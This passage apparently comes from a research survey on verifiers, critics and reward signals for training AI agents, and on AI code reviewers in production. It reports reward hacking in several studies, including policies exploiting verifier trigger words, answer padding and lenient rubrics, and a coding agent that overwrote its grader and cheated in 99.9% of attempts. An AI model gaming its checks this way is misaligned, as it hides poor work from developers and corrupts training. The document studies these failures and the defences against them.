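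Shum and colleagues argue that calibration matters in its own right, because a calibrated score leaves the expected update unbiased. But a perfectly calibrated verifier can still give the policy nothing to learn from, as when it assigns every run the agent's average success rate. GRPO also compares rewards within a group, which cancels the level and spread of the scores. When the verifier supplies the whole reward, scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have the same effect as scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Miscalibration does harm when it distorts the scores of some runs in a group more than others, or when it changes the weight of the score relative to the test result.

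A and B also differed in their training data, though each learned from 20,000 runs. A's data had two successes per failure and came from several sources and a mixture of agents, while B's had four failures per success, came from one source, and included no runs by the Qwen models. The experiment shows that verifiers with equal selection gains can produce different training results, but it does not isolate how much of the collapse came from ranking errors, poor calibration, or B's lack of training on runs like the policy's.

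### Rewards for single steps

SWE-RM gives one score to a run that may contain a hundred actions. If the run succeeds, training reinforces its useless actions along with the useful ones. *CriticSearch* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate the two for agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. After each run, a critic uses the full record and the correct answer to label every search good or bad.

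The labels become a step reward. All the good searches in a run share a total of 1 equally, and bad searches get 0. The training algorithm then combines this with the usual advantage based on the final answer:

advantage = 0.25 × step reward + 0.75 × outcome advantage

Suppose a run contains two good searches and one redundant one. If the run succeeds with an outcome advantage of 1, each good search gets an advantage of 0.875 and the redundant one gets 0.75. If it fails with an outcome advantage of −1, each good search gets −0.625 and the redundant one gets −0.75. The policy still learns mostly from the outcome, but a good search in a failed run is penalized less than a redundant one.

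The table shows exact-match accuracy for a Qwen2.5-7B policy, averaged over four question sets. All rows use the same training method except for the critic.

| Step rewards from | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No critic | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without the correct answer | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with the correct answer | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with the correct answer | 37.7% |

Without the critic, training collapsed after about 400 of the planned 800 steps, and the first row comes from the last checkpoint before the collapse. Some of the 3.1-point gain may therefore come from longer training. The larger critic did better than the small one on three of the four sets but worse on Bamboogle. The Bamboogle percentages fit a 125-question test, which would make the difference there eight questions.

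Shang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their system, which judges actions in groups that share a subgoal, computes

step reward = action score × (0.1 + 0.9 × group score)

An action that scores 0.8 within a group that scores only 0.2 gets 0.22, so a well-executed click in a pointless detour earns little. After training on 75 tasks, the 7-billion-parameter agent UI-TARS succeeded on 34.5% of 140 tasks in Chrome and two office programs, up from 22.6% before training. It reached 30.4% when it trained on outcomes alone and 31.4% with step rewards from SeekJudge. These are averages over three evaluations of one trained model, and results varied by 5 to 6 points between evaluations. The lead over outcome rewards is about six tasks, so it could be due to chance. The scoring ran in the background, so it lowered the rate of new attempts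 only from 92 per hour to 88.

Both experiments used a prompted general-purpose model as the main critic. The results therefore provide some evidence for using step rewards with agents, but none for training a specialized verifier to produce those rewards.

### Random errors slow learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when a verifier makes errors at random. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 unless the verifier falsely rejects it, so its average reward is 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false negative rate. A wrong answer's average reward is the false positive rate, FPR. The difference between them is

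J = 1 − FPR − FNR

A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has J = 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. Correct answers still get a higher average reward than wrong ones, but the gap is 0.7 instead of 1. If J is 0, both get the same average reward and the policy drifts without learning, and if J is negative, training makes the policy worse.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The learning signal, which is the average advantage of a correct answer minus that of a wrong one, is therefore J divided by that standard deviation. If 30% of the policy's answers are correct, the verifier accepts 0.27 + 0.14 = 41% of all answers. The standard deviation is then √(0.41 × 0.59) ≈ 0.49, and the signal is 0.7 / 0.49, or about 1.42, compared with 2.18 for a perfect verifier.

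The three invented verifiers in the theory section all have J = 0.7. In best-of-8 selection they reached 59%, 65% and 84%. As training rewards they compare quite differently:

| Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Signal when 30% are correct | Signal when 90% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 1.40 | 2.74 |
| 90% | 20% | 1.42 | 1.86 |
| 72% | 2% | 1.66 | 1.47 |
| 100% | 0% | 2.18 | 3.33 |

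Of the three imperfect verifiers, the strict one gives the strongest signal while the policy is weak and the weakest once the policy is good, because most of its rejections are then mistakes. In Rad and colleagues' model, the share of wrong answers late in training shrinks as 1/t², where t is training time, if the verifier never rejects a correct answer, but only as 1/t if it sometimes does. Doubling the training time would therefore cut the remaining errors to a quarter in the first case and to a half in the second.

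The model predicts that any positive J leads to the same final accuracy given unlimited training. It assumes that the policy already produces some correct answers, since training cannot reinforce an answer that never occurs. Real training is finite, so errors lower the final accuracy. When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with randomly flipped rewards, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted. But false positives reduced accuracy more than false negatives did. According to the survey by Gupta and Joshi, the policy scored 20.8 with clean rewards. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

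Some policies can learn from very noisy rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 4.8% to 72.0% with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions. With correct rewards it reached 75.9%. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) was still 0.4.

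Results on Qwen models need extra caution. In another experiment, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same problems by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. The Qwen model may have memorised some of the test, since it could often complete the problems when given only their first 60%. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

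### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

The false positive rate depends on what the policy writes as well as on the verifier, so J can change during training. Suppose a verifier judges every answer correctly, except that it always accepts answers containing a certain phrase, which appears in 1% of the policy's answers. J starts at 0.99. But an answer with the phrase always gets a reward of 1, while an answer without it gets 1 only when it is correct, say 40% of the time. Training therefore makes the phrase more common. Once every answer contains it, the verifier accepts every wrong answer, J is 0, and correct answers get no more reward than wrong ones.

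*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) built such errors into the verifier for arithmetic tasks. Accuracy fell from 85.6% with a clean verifier to 0.6% when the verifier always accepted answers containing a particular trigger word. With a different trigger, it levelled off at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. The damage depended on how much more reward the trigger earned and how often the policy produced it before training. Neither the overall error rate nor J predicted the damage.

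Policies also find verifier errors that nobody planted. The survey describes *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a study of mathematics verifiers in which a policy learned to fool a fine-tuned generative verifier but not a discriminative one. The generative verifier's reward diverged from true correctness at around step 450. In separate tests, simple patterns fooled generative verifiers, fine-tuned or not, in up to 77.9% of cases, while discriminative verifiers resisted them. Written reasoning improves a verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers, but here it gave the policy more to exploit.

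A step verifier can fail in the same way. When researchers used one as the outcome reward for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the model's accuracy on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%, even though the reward had been rising. In another study in the survey, rephrasing a policy's answers without changing their content removed 43% of the reward it had gained from a step verifier. The policy had learned to write in a style the verifier scored highly.

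Training does not always make a verifier's false positives more common. In one programming experiment, incomplete tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points without changing accuracy on new problems, and the policy did not learn to produce more of the wrong programs that passed. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) offers an explanation based on a very small model trained on 64 multiplication problems. The verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer for each problem, so the number of verifier errors stayed fixed while the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

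When the verifier accepted different wrong answers on each problem, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong fell from about 13% to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answers on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16% on average and accuracy was 84%, down from 97%. The problems share the model's weights, so rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes it more likely on all of them, and rejecting it on one makes it less likely on all of them. Training a separate copy of the model for each problem removed the effect. The 16% average varied widely between runs, and whether hacking rose above its starting level depended on the learning rate. A more reliable finding, and a practical one, is that two repairs to the verifier that removed equal numbers of errors gave final accuracies up to 38 points apart, depending on whether they removed the mistakes that the model repeated across problems.

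### Rubrics with a weak and a strong verifier

To detect reward hacking, researchers need a second, better judgment of the same outputs. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) used a panel of three strong models for this: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, answered medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric, a weighted list of things a good answer should contain, and a prompted verifier decided which items the answer satisfied.

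The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model that agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical items. The strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1%. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the items for which the policy had just begun to receive credit and counted how many were rejected by all three panel members.

| Training verifier | Wrong new credits, medicine | Wrong new credits, science |
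|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak verifier, about two thirds of the new credit the policy received was undeserved. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, this policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving. Larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak verifier in the same way.

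The two verifiers made similar errors, but the weak one made them about seven times as often. Both gave credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, only implied a required statement, or mentioned the right topic without making the right claim. A policy can learn to produce all three kinds of answer through general habits, such as covering many topics vaguely.

The strong verifier still did not prevent hacking, because the policy could exploit the rubric. When the panel used the rubric to compare the trained medical policy with the original model, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and very little penalised errors or padding. The trained policy's answers were more complete but much longer, less relevant and less accurate. A better verifier applies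 such a rubric more faithfully but cannot add the missing criteria.

The panel is also made of language models, so it could miss the same errors as the verifiers. Each configuration had only one training run.

### Hacking measured against an exact checker

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) uses a task whose correct answers can be computed, which avoids a judge's errors. A set of rules decides whether to allow or block a request, based on ten features such as the user's role and the target domain. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, has to state the decision and name the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can compute exactly which features caused each decision. This exact checker scored every training answer, but the policy's reward came from one of several flawed verifiers.

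One flawed verifier checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. Suppose three features are responsible. An answer that names two of them has perfect precision and a recall of 2/3, for an exact F1 score of 0.80. An answer that names all three plus five irrelevant ones has a precision of 3/8 and perfect recall, for an F1 of 0.55. The flawed verifier gives the longer answer full marks and the shorter one a lower score, even though the shorter one has the higher F1.

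During training, the policy learned to pad its answers, eventually naming between 7.5 and 8.6 features in each. In one run, its score from the flawed verifier ended at 0.940 on held-out rules, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact checker raised the true score to 0.871.

| Training reward | Final true score |
|---|---|
| Exact checker (two runs) | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Outdated rules (two runs) | 0.875 and 0.840 |
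| Prompted judge, Claude Haiku | 0.865 |
| 5% random errors per feature | 0.821 |
| Decision only, features ignored | 0.714 |
| 30% random errors per feature | 0.641 |
| Padding accepted (two runs) | 0.667 and 0.639 |

The verifier that ignored the features did harm for a different reason. Nearly every answer stated the right decision, so in 137 of 150 steps all the answers in a group earned the same reward and the policy learned nothing from those steps. The verifier with outdated rules gave scores that were far too low but ranked answers almost correctly, and the policy trained on it did as well as the exact control. This fits how group-based training works, since shifting every score in a group by the same amount has no effect.

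Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier scored the worse of two answers higher, and whether its scores tended to be too high or too low. Among verifiers that misranked answers equally often, those that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low. Misrankings by a verifier that scores too high reward some bad behaviour that the policy can learn, whereas misrankings by one that scores too low mostly leave good answers unrewarded.

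A second implementation reproduced the direction of these results but not their size. Training with the verifier that accepted padding reduced the true score in all ten repeat runs, by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. Differences in numerical precision and the number of trained weights did not explain the gap. The prompted judge also had only one run, so its good result shows only that such a judge can work on a task where its rankings are accurate.

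### Better verifiers and their limits

Greater verifier accuracy on a fixed test translates poorly into training gains. Gupta and Joshi cite xVerify, a trained verifier that was far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker for mathematics but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Using a small model to recheck only the answers that the rules reject worked better. One such verifier, TinyV, added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. The errors in the rules it corrects are mostly false rejections, which a policy cannot exploit as it can false acceptances.

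If developers know the error rates, they can also correct the reward:

corrected reward = (reward − FPR) / J

With an FPR of 0.2 and J = 0.7, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29. Correct answers then average 1 and wrong ones average 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. The correction has to come after the group normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it, and a small J makes the corrected rewards very noisy. The correction also assumes that the verifier's errors are random, and nobody has tested it against errors that a policy can trigger.

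Retraining the verifier helps with known exploits. In one experiment, a prompted judge's false acceptances caused training to collapse in five of ten runs on MATH, usually because the policy stopped writing solutions. Searching for inputs that fooled the judge and fine-tuning it to reject them cut the average number of false acceptances during training from 655 to 42 and stopped the collapses. A new search still found inputs that fooled the retrained judge between 9% and 31% of the time. DeepSeekMath-V2 also kept retraining its verifier as its generator improved, but with labels from the verifier's own repeated checks.

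Limiting the verifier's role can be more effective than improving it. The study in which GSM8K accuracy fell to 31% avoided the hacking by consulting the step verifier only when every attempt at a problem had failed the answer check. SWE-RM's combined reward has a similar safeguard, since a high verifier score can't make a failed patch outrank a successful one. Both methods need a trustworthy check of the outcome, though even occasional access to one helps. In the arithmetic experiments with planted errors, using a perfect verifier on every tenth step turned a permanent plateau into a delay. Preventing collapse required using one on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

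Where no such check exists, developers can at least tell when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues used only the policy's own probabilities to measure how much its ordinary answers resembled those it gave when the rubric was in its prompt. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak verifier's reward kept rising to the end.

Agents may be able to tamper with the checker itself. In one coding experiment, Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that graded it, and it ended up cheating in 99.9% of attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. Penalising attempts in which the model's internal state resembled cheating reduced the rate to 24.9%, but the model still solved only 12.0% of the problems. Closing the loopholes in advance worked better in a test of agents that use tools, where it cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts without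 lowering task success. That test involved no training, so the agents had no chance to learn to bypass the fixes. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tried a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models.

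## Evidence from production use and from human reviewers

The experiments so far all had a way to grade the agent's work, such as hidden tests or a reference answer. Everyday work seldom has one. A developer might ask a coding agent for a change, correct it twice, edit some of the code by hand and merge the result a week later. Records of such work show whether a verifier works on real requests and whether people act on a critic's comments, but they seldom show what would have happened without the critic, because developers choose whether to use one.

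### A critic trained on real sessions

In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier using 38,241 conversations between users and a coding agent made by the company OpenHands. They call the verifier a critic, although it only outputs scores.

They divided the conversations into 151,837 segments. A segment starts with a user's message and ends when the agent declares its work finished, so a request followed by two corrections makes three segments.

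Two kinds of outcome label came from pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project reviews before merging them. The merge label records whether the project accepted the pull request. It covers 6% of segments, and every segment behind the same pull request gets the same label, even if the user threw away the code from one of them. Code survival covers only about 4% of segments but gives each its own value:

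survival = the segment's lines that remain in the final merged change / all lines that the segment added or modified

Suppose the agent saves two sets of changes during a segment, one of 80 lines and one of 20. If 60 lines of the first and 10 of the second remain at the merge, survival is 70/100, or 0.7. If the user has the agent undo both sets in the next segment, survival is 0.

Neither label measures correctness. A faulty line survives if nobody notices the fault, and a correct one disappears if somebody reorganises the file. Survival also does not account for bugs found after the merge. Merging is an even weaker signal where review has become lenient or automated, because, as *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) points out, the check that code must pass has then changed.

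### Learning from segments without an outcome

To use the other segments, Wang and colleagues defined 24 behavioural features recognisable from the conversation alone. Thirteen describe the agent's failings, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests or repeating a failed action. Nine describe the user's reaction, such as frustration or a request to undo the work, and two describe technical faults in the environment. They used OpenAI's o3 to mark the features in each segment, giving it the segment and the user's next message, if there was one, but not the outcome.

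The critic is a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters that has one output for each feature and one for success. Training adds up the errors:

loss = error on the features + error on the outcome, if known

Training on segments without an outcome label still teaches the model to recognise features such as untested code, which may help it predict success. The trained critic takes about one second per segment, while o3 takes 17 seconds to mark the features.

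The features predict test results much better than they predict real outcomes. The table shows the difference in success rate between segments with and without each feature.

| Feature | SWE-bench | Real sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the request | −25 points | −5 points |
| Incomplete implementation | −21 points | +1 point |
| Insufficient testing | −21 points | −1 point |
| Repeated a failed action | −20 points | +6 points |
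| User asked to remove or undo the work | – | −13 points |

One likely reason is that a user can ask the agent to finish an incomplete change, so the code from the first attempt survives, whereas the same attempt fails on a benchmark.

### Benchmark training and real outcomes

Wang and colleagues then tested critics on real segments held out of training. Each AUC in the table measures how well a critic predicted the kind of label in that column. The critics trained on real sessions had learned from the same kind of label they were tested on.

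| Training | AUC, merge labels | AUC, code survival |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Real sessions, outcomes only | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Real sessions, outcomes and features | 0.58 | 0.69 |

The critic trained only on benchmark runs was no better than guessing on real sessions. But it was also poor on benchmarks, where using it to choose among attempts at SWE-bench tasks gave results 12 points worse than choosing at random. It was trained on just 4,238 runs, so the result doesn't show how a strong benchmark-trained verifier such as SWE-RM, which was trained on 100,000 runs, would do on real sessions.

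*Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (OpenHands, 2026) cites AUCs of 0.58 for merging and 0.69 for code survival as evidence that survival is the better training signal. But the two AUCs measure predictions of different outcomes, and the signals nearly tie without the behavioural features, which raised the AUC for survival and lowered it for merging. The 0.69 also depends on counting a segment as a success only if every line survived. The AUC was 0.54 with a cutoff of half the lines, and 0.51 when the critic learned to predict the exact fraction of lines that survived.

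### Selection and early stopping with the OpenHands critic

The best critic also chose among eight finished attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. Its choices succeeded 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. A critic trained on survival without the features reached 63.6%.

These figures cover only the 148 tasks on which some attempts succeeded and others failed. On the other 352, all eight attempts had the same result, so choosing among them made no difference. Over all 500 tasks, the critic raised the success rate from 73.2% to 77.8%, which is 38% of the possible improvement.

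Part of that gain may come from the critic preferring the stronger model's runs in the combined set. When it chose among four attempts by a single model, it gained only 3.9 points over chance with Sonnet and 2.6 with Opus, again on tasks with mixed results.

For early stopping, the system makes one attempt at a time and submits the first one that scores above 0.5, up to a limit of eight. On the tasks with mixed results, Wang and colleagues report a gain of 17.7 points over random selection with 1.35 attempts on average, 83% fewer than eight. This gain is hard to interpret because the critic trained on benchmark runs, which ranked attempts worse than chance, still gained 12.9 points by the same measure. The critic without behavioural features gained 19.1 points, slightly more than the 17.7, with 1.76 attempts on average.

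The critic was less useful for choosing training data. Fine-tuning a coding model on the 3,673 segments that the critic rated highest raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 46.6% to 47.8%, a gain of six tasks. Fine-tuning on the same number of segments whose code had actually survived raised it to 50.4%.

Wang and colleagues compared their critics with one another and with chance, but not with a strong prompted judge. Several of the researchers work for OpenHands, which sells the product that contains the critic. OpenHands describes the critic as "highly experimental" on its documentation page *Critic (Experimental)*, but turns it on automatically for customers of its model service.

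### CriticGPT and planted bugs

Critics can also write for people. OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly on ratings by paid contractors, so a bug that a contractor overlooks can end up being rewarded. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family, called CriticGPT, to point out such bugs in writing. Most of its training data came from bugs that contractors had planted:

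1. A contractor edited code by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, and described the bug as a code reviewer would.
2. The contractor checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three tries.
3. The same contractor rated several critiques of the altered code.
4. A reward model learned to predict these ratings, and CriticGPT learned by reinforcement learning to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

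A rater who knows where the bug is can easily tell whether a critique found it. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

Other contractors, who did not know who had written each critique, preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT also caught many more of the planted bugs than they did. McAleese and colleagues estimated, by rough extrapolation, that a prompted model would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match CriticGPT on planted bugs, which are the kind it had trained on. On ChatGPT's own bugs, CriticGPT without the search described next was more precise than prompted ChatGPT but could be less complete.

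A critique with more comments catches more bugs and also invents more. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest total:

total = reward model's score + c × number of comments

Suppose one critique has a score of 2.0 and two comments, and another has a score of 1.6 and five comments. With c = 0.1, the totals are 2.2 and 2.1, so the shorter critique ranks higher. Raising c to 0.2 changes the totals to 2.4 and 2.6, which puts the longer one first. A developer can therefore adjust the balance between score and number of comments without retraining the critic.

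In the trial of human-plus-critic teams, contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, often deleting comments and less often adding their own. The teams' critiques were more complete than those of people working alone and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own. The teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, so the people mainly contributed by removing false alarms. The Decoder's *CriticGPT* reports OpenAI's overall figure that people assessed code better with the critic's help in 60% of cases.

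McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor who read its critique found a serious one in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second contractors marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. The comparison makes the critic look slightly better than it is, because the 24% figure covers only answers that it had already flagged.

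The tests used short, standalone pieces of code. The researchers also didn't train a new ChatGPT on the improved ratings, so they don't know whether catching more bugs leads to a better model.

### A reviewer that developers keep switched on

By late 2025, OpenAI had a code reviewer in daily use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was trained as part of the coding model GPT-5-Codex. Unlike CriticGPT, the reviewer can search the whole project and run code. When GPT-5 was prompted with only the changed lines, it found many important bugs but also raised many false alarms. With access to the project and the ability to run code, it found more bugs and raised fewer false alarms, and dedicated training improved the results further.

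Trębacz and colleagues accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. They express the value of a comment as

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 15. If missing a bug would waste an hour, a comment about it is worth posting when it is at least 27% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 80% if missing the bug would waste only 10 minutes.

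Trębacz and colleagues consider it acceptable for a verifier used as a training reward to be oversensitive, since no person has to read its false alarms. They warn against using the same verifier both as a training reward and to produce output that people read.

In October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Inside the company, authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. The rate was 53% for pull requests by people and 46% for those written entirely by Codex. The reviewer and the Codex agent use the same underlying model, so shared blind spots could explain the gap. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer also found a smaller share of the bugs in Codex's code than in people's code. But the gap may also reflect differences in how the developers who handle Codex's pull requests respond to comments.

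### What counts as an accepted comment

Other companies report similar rates. Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses a language model to judge how many of the bugs reported by its code reviewer, Bugbot, the code's author fixed before merging. Kaplan, in *Building a better Bugbot*, reports that the share fixed rose from 52% in July 2025 to over 70% in January 2026, while the number of bugs reported per review rose from 0.4 to 0.7. Fixed bugs per review therefore rose from about 0.2 to 0.5. Much of the improvement came from a redesign that lets a model call tools and decide where to look.

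Zhao later reported in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* that Bugbot scored 78%, while five competitors scored between 31% and 63%. Cursor chose the measure and ran the comparison, and it had already spent months improving Bugbot on that measure.

Independent researchers have found both higher and lower rates, mainly because they counted different things. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) counted a comment as useful if a person marked the discussion resolved or said the problem had been dealt with. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) classified developers' replies to CodeRabbit, a popular review tool. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) counted how often suggested code ended up in the project.

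| Source and reviewer | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cynthia and colleagues: mostly Copilot, Cursor and Codex | a person resolved the comment | 71% |
| Trębacz and colleagues: Codex, inside OpenAI | the author changed the code | 53% |
| Zhao: CodeRabbit | a model judged the comment addressed | 49% |
| Lin and colleagues: CodeRabbit | the developer's reply accepted the comment | 36% |
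| Zhong and colleagues: 16 AI reviewers | the project adopted the suggested code | 17% |

The two CodeRabbit figures differ by 13 points for the same product. Lin and colleagues could use only the 9% of comments that had a reply, and developers may be more likely to reply when they disagree. Zhong and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they applied the same measure to human reviewers, and found that projects adopted 56.5% of the code they suggested. The comparison is imperfect because human and AI reviewers comment on different problems, and code authors may feel more obliged to follow a colleague.

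An unresolved comment can be correct, because the code's author may agree with it but put off the fix. Zhao still counts it as a false positive. Cynthia and colleagues read discussions of unresolved comments and found that the most common explanations were that the suggestion was incorrect or that the author had designed the code that way on purpose.

A comment can also be marked as resolved while the bug remains. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject every quantity of zero or less but accepts −3. The developer reformats the line, which makes the comment outdated without fixing the bug. A later change rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. Alenezi built artificial histories of this kind and tested a rule that treats a comment as resolved once the line it refers to has changed. The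 rule wrongly classified 72.9% of the still-buggy versions as resolved. The rate in real projects may be very different, but the error would inflate any acceptance figure based on changed lines.

### False alarms and missed faults

Anthropic has used its own review system on most of its pull requests for several months. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the system reports problems in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. Engineers marked less than 1% of its findings as incorrect, but the true rate of false alarms may be higher because engineers may ignore a bad comment without marking it. InfoQ (2026) reports that the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%.

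None of these figures covers the bugs that a reviewer misses. Researchers can count those only if they know about the bugs from another source. The developer of Sashiko, an AI reviewer for the Linux kernel, tested it on 1,000 recent bugs that kernel developers had already found and fixed. Sashiko detected 53% of them, according to *The Sashiko patch-review system*. Human reviewers had missed all 1,000, but the sample could only include bugs they had missed, because bugs caught in review never enter the kernel. The result shows that Sashiko could add to human review, not that it is better. Sashiko is also a prompted system, which in this test used Gemini 3.1 Pro with a set of instructions for each part of the kernel, as the Linux Foundation's *About Sashiko* explains.

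Kernel maintainers disagree about Sashiko's false alarms. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) reports that Andrew Morton, who wants to make Sashiko mandatory for memory management code, cited a hit rate of about 60% on actual bugs. Lorenzo Stoakes replied that this is the rate per review, not per comment. If every review had three comments and 60% of reviews contained exactly one real bug, only 20% of the comments would be right.

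Small trained models may help filter out some bad comments. Lin and colleagues trained models to predict which CodeRabbit comments developers would reject, and the best reached an F1 score of 76%, compared with 64% for large prompted models. But developers rejected 56% of the comments in the data. Always predicting rejection would give an F1 score of about 72% for rejected comments, so the 76% may overstate how useful the filter is.

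### Separating the critic's effect from everything else

Field data can reveal effects that a benchmark cannot, because people change how they work when a critic is available. Trębacz and colleagues worry that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee. A reviewer can also speed up individual reviews and still leave maintainers with more work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) examines projects on GitHub after it introduced its Copilot reviewer in February 2025. At first, projects that adopted the reviewer received many more pull requests, which gave their maintainers more to review. Later, people submitted fewer, but the increase from automated accounts persisted. Pull requests by people took less time to review and merge, while those from automated accounts took longer.

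Xu and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time in projects that adopt a tool with changes in projects that don't. It assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the tool. Most company reports have no comparison group. *The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, 2026) reports that the average time to merge fell by 58% after OpenHands introduced a review bot in one of its own projects. But the project more than doubled in size over the same period, and the kinds of changes and the agents writing them may have shifted too. OpenAI's observation that fewer merged changes needed later bug fixes also lacks a comparison group.

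Many studies of AI-written pull requests use the same large public dataset, but *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that these studies reach opposite conclusions about acceptance and review effort, depending on which agents and projects they include.

In late 2024, Meta tested a tool that turns a reviewer's comment into a proposed code change. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes the randomized trial, in which one group saw the proposed changes and a control group did not. Reviews took longer in the group with the tool because reviewers felt responsible for checking the generated code as well as the author's. The slowdown disappeared when Meta showed the full change only to authors and collapsed it for reviewers.
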